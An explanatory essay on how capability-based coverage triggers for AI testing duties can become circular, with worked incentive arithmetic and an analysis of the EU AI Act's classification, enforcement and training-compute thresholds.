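# The circularity of capability-based triggers for AI testing duties

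## What is a coverage trigger, and how can one run in a circle?

Frontier AI regulation is the part of AI law that governs the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its central duty is to test a model for dangerous abilities and reduce any risks found. Only some developers owe that duty. (A developer is the company that makes a model and answers for it; European law calls it a "provider".) The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required safety-test results only for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Any such law needs a rule for deciding which models or companies the duty covers, and the coverage trigger is the fact on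 which that rule depends.

There are two reasons not to cover everyone. First, Toner and Fist, two policy researchers summarising a series of workshops on the subject, point out that cutting-edge systems make up a small fraction of the AI in use, so a rule meant for them has to single them out. The second reason is proportionality, the principle that a legal burden should match the risk that justifies it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, gives examples from other fields. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall outside the enterprise coverage rule of the Fair Labor Standards Act and so are exempt from its record-keeping duties, while banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra attention from the Federal Reserve.

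Both of those are thresholds, which are also the de facto method in AI policy, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) observes. Under the California report's definition, a quantity is compared with a fixed value, and entities above that value get more scrutiny than those below it. The quantity can describe the company (its head count, for example), the cost of building the model, the model's performance, or its impact once people use it. A trigger can also be a regulator's decision about a particular model, which lawyers call a designation, or a description in words of what a covered model can do.

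That last option is appealing because it fits the California report's default advice, which is to pick a threshold that matches the purpose of the law. If legislators worry about models that help people break into computer networks, the matching test is whether a model can do so. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) likewise treats capability as a better proxy for risk than the amount of computation used in training. It treats estimates of the risk itself as better still, but too unreliable to decide anything on their own. Legislators who start from the danger will therefore tend to choose capability as the trigger, but it is difficult to find out what a model can do.

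### How anyone learns what a model can do

Developers train a model on a great deal of data rather than programming each ability, so they find out afterwards what it can do, mostly by testing it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the two common kinds of test. A benchmark, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, is a standard set of questions or tasks with fixed scoring, so testers can use it to compare models. Red-teaming is less standardised and goes deeper. Testers, often experts in a field such as biology or computer security, probe for one particular ability or behaviour.

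The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing time that testers use to draw out what a model can do. A model that fails a problem when asked for a bare answer may solve it when asked to reason step by step. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as multiplying the training computation by 5 to 20. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

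*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this mathematically. In one scenario, the tests work well up to a certain level of capability, then the detection rate drops to 0.1, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the resources to design new tests. Above that level, the estimate of what the AI can do falls further and further behind the truth, and a system can cross the danger line without anyone noticing. The scenario is stylised and its numbers are assumptions, but it illustrates that thin testing makes models look weaker than they are.

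All this makes a thorough assessment expensive. A full evaluation is the assessment of dangerous capabilities and risks that a law requires for covered models. A screening test is a cheap, standard test used only to decide whether a model needs a full evaluation.

### The circle

Suppose a law makes capability its trigger and says nothing more about who must test. Its logic then runs as follows.

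1. The duty to test applies to covered models.
2. The law covers a model if the model's capability passes a certain line.
3. People learn whether a model's capability passes the line by testing it.
4. No developer need test a model before the law covers it.

Such a law can apply even though it requires no test until a model is covered, because a model can be covered without having been tested. Step 2 makes coverage depend on capability, and a model has its capabilities whether or not anyone has measured them. A law that obliges owners to remove asbestos from their buildings works the same way. From the day it takes effect, it binds every owner whose building contains asbestos, including one who has never taken a sample and sincerely believes the walls are clean, so an owner can have the duty without anyone knowing it.

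So there is no contradiction. (There would be something much closer to one if the statute covered only models whose dangerous capability *a test has demonstrated*. Under that wording an untested model really does fall outside the law, and the duty doesn't exist at all until somebody volunteers a result. A few words of drafting decide which situation a country is in.)

The remaining problem is one of knowledge, and behind it is a problem of incentives. American law on lead in children's products avoids both. The limit is 100 parts per million, and checking whether a toy meets it requires a laboratory. But the limit applies to products intended for children 12 and under, and a manufacturer knows without a laboratory whether it makes those. The measurement therefore determines only whether the toy is acceptable, not whether the limit applies to it. In the four steps above, one measurement has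 to determine both.

### A developer that has run no tests

Suppose a company called Larkspur has just finished training a model. The law where it operates requires a full evaluation of any model that can give a novice serious help in attacking computer networks. Larkspur's model can do this, and competent testers would find that out within a couple of weeks, but Larkspur has not checked.

Larkspur owes a full evaluation today, but neither it nor the regulator knows that. If the regulator asks whether the law covers the model, Larkspur can truthfully reply that it has no evidence that it does. The regulator has none either, and the law doesn't let it order a test without first showing that the model is over the line. A rival that ran the tests on an identical model now has a report in its files, a legal duty it can't deny, and a bill. These two situations can persist side by side, because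 the rival can't unlearn its result and nothing pushes Larkspur to run the tests.

Some made-up figures show how strong the incentive not to test can be. Suppose testing for this one ability costs $0.2 million, the full evaluation and the duties that follow from it cost $5 million, and Larkspur privately puts the chance that its model is over the line at 30%. If Larkspur tests, and obeys the law when the result is bad, its expected cost is 0.2 + 0.3 × 5 = $1.7 million. If it doesn't test, suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody else discovers a model over the line, in which case Larkspur pays a $15 million fine on top of the $5 million. Its expected cost is then 0.3 × 0.05 × 20 = $0.3 million, which is $1.4 million less than if it tests.

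In general, write *t* for the cost of the test, *C* for the cost of being covered, *F* for the fine, *p* for the developer's own estimate that the model is over the line, and *q* for the chance that someone else discovers a model that is. A developer that cares only about expected cost will test when

*q* > (*t* + *pC*) / (*p*(*F* + *C*)).

For Larkspur that comes to about 28%. Making the test free lowers it only to 25%, because Larkspur is mainly avoiding the consequences of a bad result, and the price of the test matters very little. Developers who are confident that the law doesn't apply to them have the least reason to check. If Larkspur thought the chance of being over the line was 5%, for example, *q* would have to exceed 45%.

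Developers do test their models in practice. They publish benchmark scores to win customers, and Heim and Koessler note that some companies at the frontier have reported finding no dangerous capabilities in their models. The circularity therefore matters less for companies that would test anyway, out of caution or for their reputation. But a company can run the benchmarks that make its model look good and skip the worrying ones, or run those with little elicitation. The arithmetic above applies to each of these choices, as it does to scoring low on purpose.

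New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence of what happens when the people subject to a law decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law requires automated tools used in hiring and promotion to be independently audited every year for race and gender bias, and the results to be published. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers have wide latitude in judging whether theirs do. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the transparency notices that the law also requires. Some of the 373 employers without a published audit may have broken the law, and some may have no tool that it covers, but outsiders can't tell which. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may think it safer for a client to ignore the law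 than to publish an unfavourable audit that could serve as evidence in a discrimination suit.

The parallel isn't exact, because an employer can tell whether its software "substantially assists" a decision by examining its hiring process and reading the statute, without measuring anything, while a developer that hasn't tested its model may honestly not know whether the model is covered. If anything, this makes the AI case harder, since a regulator can at least confront an employer with facts the employer already has.

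### Ways out

The circle depends on all four steps, so a legislature can break it by changing one of them. It can tie the duty to a proxy for capability that is easy to establish before any test, such as training computation in the EU's Act. It can require a cheap screening test of every developer in a broad class, regardless of what each believes about its own models. Or it can let someone other than the developer make the finding, such as a regulator or an independent scientific panel.

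Each of these makes the law depend on a new fact, which can be a bad choice in its own way. Heim and Koessler list the features a good metric for this purpose should have, and the California report has a shorter, overlapping list. Four of these features bear directly on the circularity and serve as the standards for judging any trigger.

A trigger should be known before the assessment it is meant to set off. Otherwise the rule is circular, because a developer would have to carry out the assessment to learn whether it was required. Timing also matters for other duties. A developer can estimate its training computation while budgeting, but it cannot get test results until there is a model to test, or count users until the model is released. The California report observes that it makes little sense to impose rules on the handling of training data if a developer learns only after deployment that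 the rules applied.

An outsider should be able to check the trigger, but the two lists differ on which kind is easier to check. The California report suggests that outsiders can rerun a risk evaluation, whereas checking training computation may require monitoring the hardware. Heim and Koessler rate computation as easier to verify, since firms that rent out computing capacity can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model. The answer depends largely on who the outsider is. A university researcher with access to a released model can repeat a test but can't see into a data centre, whereas the data centre's operator can see the computing use but can't repeat the test.

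A developer should be able to get under a trigger's threshold only by giving up something it values. Toner and Fist give a cautionary example. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many people and businesses responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones, which costs almost nothing and still moves the full amount.

Finally, the trigger should correlate with the risk, though no available fact does so perfectly. According to Heim and Koessler, training computation correlates with a model's error on its training task, that error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, so even perfect knowledge of capability would not be enough to determine it. When the correlation is loose, harmless models face expensive duties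 and dangerous ones escape them.

A trigger that does well on the first three standards often does poorly on the fourth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that thresholds based on computation, revenue and spending are popular because, though imperfect proxies, they are easier to administer and let companies predict whether they will be covered. Heim and Koessler would let the quality of the trigger limit the weight of the duty. A crude proxy can justify a light, provisional duty, such as notifying the regulator or examining the model more closely, while heavier and more final duties wait for better evidence about what the model can do.

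## Is the EU AI Act circular?

The EU's AI Act bases its heaviest testing duty on a model's capabilities, so a provider may need to test a model to learn whether the duty applies. The Act avoids this problem for the largest models by presuming that they qualify based on their training compute. The provider of a smaller model can still have a duty to do a full evaluation without knowing it, and whether anyone finds out depends mostly on what the regulator decides to investigate.

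The Act sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers. All providers must document their models, and providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them and reduce their risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

### From the definition to the duty

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it can do at least as much as the leading general-purpose models, going by the capabilities "recorded" in those models. Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, repeats the wording. A provider has to compare its model with the most advanced ones, which keep changing. The definition doesn't mention any particular danger, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The word "recorded" applies only to the most advanced models, whose capabilities somebody must have measured for a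 comparison to be possible. The provider's own model needs no such record, so it can have high-impact capabilities even if nobody has tested it.

Article 51, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, then places a model in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, "evaluated" with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The word "evaluated" has two possible readings. It may describe how to establish the capabilities, in which case a model belongs in the upper tier from the day it has them, like the untested building under the asbestos law. Or it may be a condition, in which case a model stays out of that tier until somebody evaluates it, and the Act comes close to an outright contradiction.

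The rest of the text supports the milder reading. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the requirement, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, so the two weeks can start before anyone has a test result. The Act also lets computation alone establish high-impact capabilities, which would be odd if no model could have them without an evaluation. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

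Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Recital 111 describes computation as one of the relevant approximations of capability, and provides for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve.

When it notifies the Commission, a provider can contest the result by arguing that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the arguments lack substance, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier. The article mentions only systemic risk, but under the Commission's *General FAQ* on the general-purpose rules, a provider can also argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. A company whose expensive model turned out mediocre would more naturally make this second argument.

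The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by designation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can do this if it decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Article 55 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) then requires the provider of an upper-tier model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. Article 55 requires this full evaluation only of upper-tier providers.

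### What the Commission weighs when it designates

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for a designation. They differ a good deal in when somebody can know them.

| Criterion | When the fact is available | Does it take a test? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model | When the provider fixes the design | No |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Before training | No, though quality is a matter of judgement |
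| (c) Training compute, or an estimate from cost, time or energy | Roughly when the provider plans the run, exactly when it ends | No |
| (d) Input and output modalities, such as text, images or biological sequences | When the provider fixes the design | No, except to compare the model with the best of its type |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks | After training | Yes, apart from design facts such as the tools the model can use |
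| (f) Reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users | After release | No, but it takes users |
| (g) Number of registered end users | After release | No, but it takes users |

The Commission could in principle designate a model without any test results, because recital 111 calls for an overall assessment and sets no minimum for any single criterion. User numbers might justify such a designation, since a model can qualify through its impact as well as its capabilities.

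Design facts are weaker evidence. The number of parameters and the amount of data largely determine how much computation a training run takes, so a model below the compute threshold will usually be small by those measures too. A model's modalities show whether it is a chatbot or an image generator, but not how capable it is. A model that gets unusual ability out of modest computation therefore stands out mainly under (e), and perhaps for the quality of its data, which is hard to judge from outside. So the criteria that need no test are least informative about the models that designation is meant to catch.

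### A model above the threshold

Suppose that Larkspur, the imaginary company that hadn't tested its model, now operates in the EU and is planning a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations. Before there is a model to test, Larkspur knows from its own plans that the presumption will apply. It notifies the Commission, and once the model exists it carries out the evaluation that Article 55 requires. The result affects what Larkspur must do about the model's risks, but not whether it had to run the evaluation, so the duty isn't circular, just as the lead limit for toys isn't.

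If Larkspur thinks the finished model is unexceptional and wants it out of the upper tier, ignorance of the model's capabilities no longer helps, because the presumption stands until Larkspur rebuts it with evidence. The most direct evidence is test results compared with those of the leading models. Stalling doesn't help either. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the extra duties end when the provider is told that the Commission has accepted its arguments, but if the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

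The earlier figures show how far this changes the incentive. Keep the $0.2 million test and the $5 million cost of coverage, and let 30% now be the chance that the model matches the leaders. If Larkspur does nothing, it pays the full $5 million. If it tests, and the Commission accepts a good result, its expected cost is 0.2 + 0.3 × 5 = $1.7 million. Testing saves $3.3 million on average, where before the same test made Larkspur $1.4 million worse off. (The real saving would be smaller, because Larkspur has to comply while the Commission makes up its mind.) In the same symbols as before, a presumption makes the developer test when

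*t* < (1 − *p*)*C*.

For Larkspur, this fails only if it is more than 96% sure that the model matches the leaders. It then has no use for a rebuttal and carries out the full evaluation.

However, Larkspur has to submit its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training has finished, when there is nothing to test. It would then have to argue from forecasts, for instance from how its smaller models performed. But the Commission can reject a forecast it finds unconvincing, and the model then stays covered, so doubt about the model's capabilities leads to an evaluation rather than an exemption. A more serious weakness is that Larkspur chooses the evidence and now wants a low score, which gives it a reason to test the model badly.

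### An untested model below the threshold

Suppose instead that Larkspur used 8 × 10^24 operations, but good data and clever methods made its model as capable as the leading ones. This is plausible, since an official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that frontier capabilities are possible with less compute.

Larkspur's case has all four steps of the circle. On the better reading of Article 51, its model is in the upper tier and Larkspur should have notified the Commission within two weeks. But the presumption doesn't apply, so Larkspur can't tell this from any simple fact. A notification must include the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the requirement, and Larkspur has none. Article 55 requires testing only from providers of models with systemic risk, and Larkspur has no particular reason to think it is one.

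The Commission's FAQ calls the capability route the "compute threshold condition" and presents designation as the provision for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the threshold. A provider below the threshold could plausibly conclude that it has no extra duties until the Commission contacts it. The FAQ can't change the statute, and the guidelines it explains aren't binding, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on those guidelines.

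The original arithmetic therefore applies again. With the same figures, Larkspur tests on its own account only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 28%. Even that assumes a fine would follow, but a legal briefing on Mondaq describes fines as a penalty for intentional or negligent breaches, so Larkspur could dispute whether an honest failure to test was negligent. The Act's other provisions help in this case to the extent that they raise the chance of discovery.

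### What the Commission can find out

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. Its first part applies to all of these providers and covers details such as the model's architecture, parameters, modalities, data and training compute, so the AI Office can get most of what it needs for criteria (a) to (d) by asking. The second part requires a detailed account of evaluation strategies, results and adversarial testing, but only for models already classified as having systemic risk, even though this is the most useful documentation for deciding that classification.

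Article 53 itself mentions evaluation results for every model, whatever the annex adds, but it doesn't name an evaluation that the provider must run. A company that has tested its model's general knowledge but never its ability to break into computer networks can file the scores it has.

Those scores may be more useful than they seem, because the EU's definition compares a model with the leading models and names no specific danger. Ordinary benchmark results are therefore some evidence of whether a model belongs in the upper tier, and a company that advertises its model as equal to the best has more or less made the Commission's case. Providers must also give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations well, which is difficult without some testing. So there are probably few strong models about which nobody knows anything, but a provider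 could easily test a strong model only lightly or keep quiet about what its scores imply.

Providers of free and open-source models need not keep the technical documentation or inform the businesses that build on their models, unless the model has systemic risk. The same circularity arises here, because a provider that has never tested its open model can't tell whether it is exempt. The problem is limited because anyone, including the AI Office, can download such a model and test it.

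Under Article 91, the Commission can request any information beyond the standard documents that it needs to assess a provider's compliance with the Act. The power covers providers in both tiers, and the scientific panel can ask the Commission to use it. Providers risk a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. But Larkspur can truthfully answer that it has no relevant results, and the article does not expressly empower the Commission to make it generate any.

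The scientific panel has 60 members, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists alerts to the AI Office and advice on classification among its tasks. Under Article 90, the panel may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. Because suspicion is enough, the panel could act on a surprising benchmark result or user reports, without any admission by the provider. After an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers to assess the matter, and under recital 163 a suspected upper-tier model should lead to follow-up.

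That leaves Article 92, which lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the European AI Board, where the member states sit. Point (1)(b) is little help with a model that hasn't yet been classified, because it allows investigations into the systemic risks of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The AI Office would first have to show that Larkspur's model is one, so the regulator would face the circularity too. Point (1)(a) has no such limit. It allows the AI Office to evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" to assess whether the provider has complied with its obligations, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. One of Larkspur's possible breaches is its failure to notify. To assess that, the AI Office has to know whether the model matches the leaders, and the information is insufficient if Larkspur replies that it has no results.

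A court would be unlikely to accept the reply from Larkspur's lawyers that the AI Office has no possible breach to investigate, because the duty to notify doesn't exist until the model meets the requirement. By that reasoning, a tax inspector could open a trader's books only after proving that the trader owed tax. The power to investigate would be useless whenever the facts were in dispute.

An alert from the panel gives the Commission a further basis to act, but Articles 52(4) and 92(1)(b) mention only alerts about concrete risks and omit alerts about suspected classification. This drafting gap probably makes little difference, because Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its investigative powers after either kind of alert, and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative without any alert.

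So the Act does provide a way out of the circularity for an untested model, and the practical arrangements for using it are now in place. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the access that evaluators can demand. This may include the model's weights (the learned parameter values), its source code, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These rules apply to evaluations of general-purpose models regardless of tier.

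The AI Office may do all this, but it is not obliged to, and it has few staff for the job. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports a staff of 145, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. She also quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible for an understaffed regulator, but it would focus the Office on companies that already know they are covered rather than on a company that nobody suspects is covered.

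Tips to the Commission may help. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. A business customer might well notice that a supposedly modest model performs as well as the leading ones. An employee can report test results that the company has withheld, but only if the company ran the tests.

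### The same problem one tier down

Articles 53, 91 and 92 apply to general-purpose models, a category defined by capability. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Someone has to test a model on a range of tasks to know whether it meets this definition. So a company that denies its model is general-purpose also denies that the Commission may use the powers in these articles to find out.

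The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) use another proxy, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the FAQ, that is roughly the computation used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission had earlier proposed a threshold of 10^22. A developer knows whether its model meets both parts of the final test without running a benchmark, since it decides what kind of output the model will produce.

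This indicator has less legal force than the 10^25 presumption because it comes from non-binding guidelines rather than the statute. A model above it may not count as general-purpose if it lacks significant generality, as might be the case for a very large model that only transcribes speech, and a model below it may qualify if it is general enough. In such cases, classification still depends on the definition, and applying the definition requires testing the model.

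Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe what that test could be in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They wrote the report as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They begin with 14 cognitive abilities drawn from research on human and artificial intelligence, then reduce these to four domains to make measurement less burdensome: attention and search; comprehension and composition; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Their procedure labels each test question with the level of ability it demands, so the results show how hard a problem the model can handle as well as how many it got right. The procedure then combines the domain results into a single measure of generality, with human performance as a reference point.

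The method of averaging domain scores can determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. For example, a model that scores 4 in three domains and 1 in the fourth (the numbers are invented) has an arithmetic mean of 3.25, a geometric mean of about 2.8 and a harmonic mean of about 2.3. The last two are lower because they give more weight to low scores. With a threshold of 3, the model would be general-purpose only under the arithmetic mean. Burden and colleagues examine all three averages but don't prescribe an average or a threshold, because they think such choices should depend on context and remain open to revision.

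Their method is much closer to the legal definition than a count of operations. But using it to decide which models the Act covers would make the trigger circular again, because a developer would have to run a battery of tests to learn whether the Act applied to it, and the Act would not require those tests until it did. The method is better suited to disputed cases, where a company claims that its large model is too narrow to count, or the AI Office suspects that a small one is general. Burden and colleagues say the final score could form part of an assessment.

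For the largest risks, the lower circle probably matters less than the upper one. An hour of use would show that a model rivalling the leading ones across many tasks is general. Specialised models, such as those that design biological sequences, are a harder case. They may be dangerous without being general, so even a perfect test of generality would not bring them under these rules.

### Enforcement since August 2026

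The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers technical discussions with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions are not sufficient.

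The Commission used its formal powers within weeks. It sent the first requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's briefing. The briefing describes one set of requests about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of released models, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the informal discussions. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It hadn't named them, and the requests didn't in themselves establish any breach (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

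Mätzler also reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, so the AI Office already sorts providers into the two tiers when it decides what to ask. He infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for both general-purpose models and systemic risk. No article explicitly states such a duty. But if the AI Office holds companies to this expectation, Larkspur can no longer excuse itself by saying it never checked, and the expectation partly takes the place of a mandatory screening test.

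Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission's overview page for providers, has no such list and mentions no designation. Because the Commission describes designation as the route for capable models below the threshold, there is little public evidence yet of how it would handle such a model.

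The threshold may change. The overview page describes it as under review. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen, lists the review among the year's priorities and work on the systemic-risk criteria among the postponed tasks. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. A higher threshold would save the providers of many mediocre models from having to rebut the presumption, but it would also remove the presumption from every other model between the old threshold and the new one. If the new threshold were 10^26, for example, Larkspur's model at 4 × 10^25 would lose the presumption, and only a test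 could then show whether Larkspur still owed a full evaluation.

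## Can training compute tell who must test?

Training compute avoids the circularity because a developer knows it before there is a model to test. But it is only a proxy for capability, and developers keep finding ways to make models more capable without using much more compute. Compute is therefore a good way to identify models that deserve a full evaluation, but a low figure is a poor reason to exempt a model from testing.

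### Two ways to count

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, the computer runs the token through the model, at a cost of about two operations per parameter, and then works backwards to correct the parameters, which takes about four more. That gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of the 10^26 in President Biden's order. The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of the training texts, but this matters little. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the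 EU AI Act*, put the figure at 4.06 × 10^25 after a more detailed calculation. (They wrote as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the advice is their own.) For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only that part.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

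Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or other calculations. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, they would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is consistent with the two to four months that large training runs usually take.

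The first method requires the model's design and the size of its dataset, which companies guard closely. The second needs less sensitive information and counts all the computation done on the chips, whatever the training technique, so it can't separate one technique from another. The annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines provides for both methods. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so Erben and colleagues propose having providers report both and using an average as the deciding figure.

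For a model near the line, even the choice of average can determine which side it falls on. Suppose one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.2 × 10^25. The geometric mean, which the main text of the study recommends, is just above 10^25, and the harmonic mean, which its annex recommends, is just below, so a legislature would have to pick one. But most models are far from the line, and leading developers' training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so errors of this size seldom change who must test.

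### What a developer knows before training

A large training run uses thousands of chips for months, so companies plan it in advance. Erben and colleagues divide this planning into stages, and the developer has a firmer estimate of the total compute at each one.

| Stage | Usual timing | How firm the compute figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Very uncertain |
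| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Rough |
| Small trial runs | 2 to 6 weeks before | Fairly reliable, though plans may change |
| Committing chips to the run | Days to 2 weeks before | High confidence |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The developer can begin measuring |
| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months later | Final |

They regard the commitment of chips as the moment when a provider "knows", in the sense of Article 52, that its model will cross the threshold. Their estimates of when this happens differ slightly: it is at most two weeks before training in the table, one to three weeks in the summary, and three to four in their advice on notification. The Act gives a provider two weeks from the time it knows, so on the summary's estimate the notification would be due between a week before training starts and a week after. Either way, the provider knows that it owes an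 evaluation months before there is a model to evaluate.

An early notice can't include much information about risk, so Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify the regulator in stages. The provider would first report its chips, expected utilisation and planned training time, then send a fuller account when training ends and another when the model is final. The regulator could use the months in between to prepare for an evaluation.

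All this assumes that a training run has a clear start. If a company trains the same model continuously, its total compute rises gradually, and there is no single moment when the company commits to crossing the line. The study suggests requiring notice when the company decides to adopt a training programme that will cross the line within a set period. That seems workable, but it depends on the company's stated intentions, which are harder to check than an order for chips.

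### Checking the figure

A company can understate the compute used in a training run or not declare the run at all. To detect understatement, the regulator can compare the two estimates of compute. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. However, the company supplies the inputs for both estimates, so it can pass this check by falsifying them consistently. The regulator can make a third estimate from electricity use if the records are detailed enough.

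Cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity, are a more independent source. Their billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the size of any training run on those chips. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act lets the regulator demand a cloud company's data at all. A customer can also split a run between several cloud companies. Some AI developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as the cloud company, so no independent company has the records.

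To find undeclared training runs, a regulator has to know who has enough chips. President Biden's order, since revoked by President Trump, required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models, and required companies to report computing clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size passes the EU's compute threshold in about three days. Meta's 16,384 chips, with a sixth of the capacity, would pass it in eighteen days. So the EU would have to keep track of much smaller clusters than the American order covered, most of them outside the EU.

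The most useful check may be to compare a model's published test scores with its declared compute, which requires no access to hardware. More compute generally means better scores, so a regulator can estimate how much compute a model probably took and investigate any model that does unusually well for its declared total. Either the company has understated its compute, or it has found a way to get leading capabilities from a small run. In the second case the declaration is honest, but the model's capabilities may still put it in the upper tier. The AI Office can therefore notice a model like Larkspur's below the threshold, provided that somebody has published scores for it.

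Some proposals also call for chips that log their own work for inspectors. These chips would be the strongest check, but the technology isn't available yet.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as an initial filter, as do Pistillo and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They argue that heavier duties should wait for test results, though Heim and Koessler would allow some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

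Pistillo and colleagues also favor testing the largest models first because some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, for example, its early models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 operations, when the scores jumped. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, because a sum is either right or wrong. If they are right, nobody can reliably forecast what a model of record size will do, and a compute trigger directs testers to the models people know least about.

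A filter can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The full evaluation corrects the first error, but nothing corrects the second, because the law does not require anyone to examine a model below the line. This is a reason to set the line low. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar suggestion when they discuss a safety buffer for improvements made after the main training run, which can be equivalent to 5 to 30 times as much training compute. A legislature worried about models as capable as one from a 10^26 run would then set its line between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25.

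### Capability that the count misses

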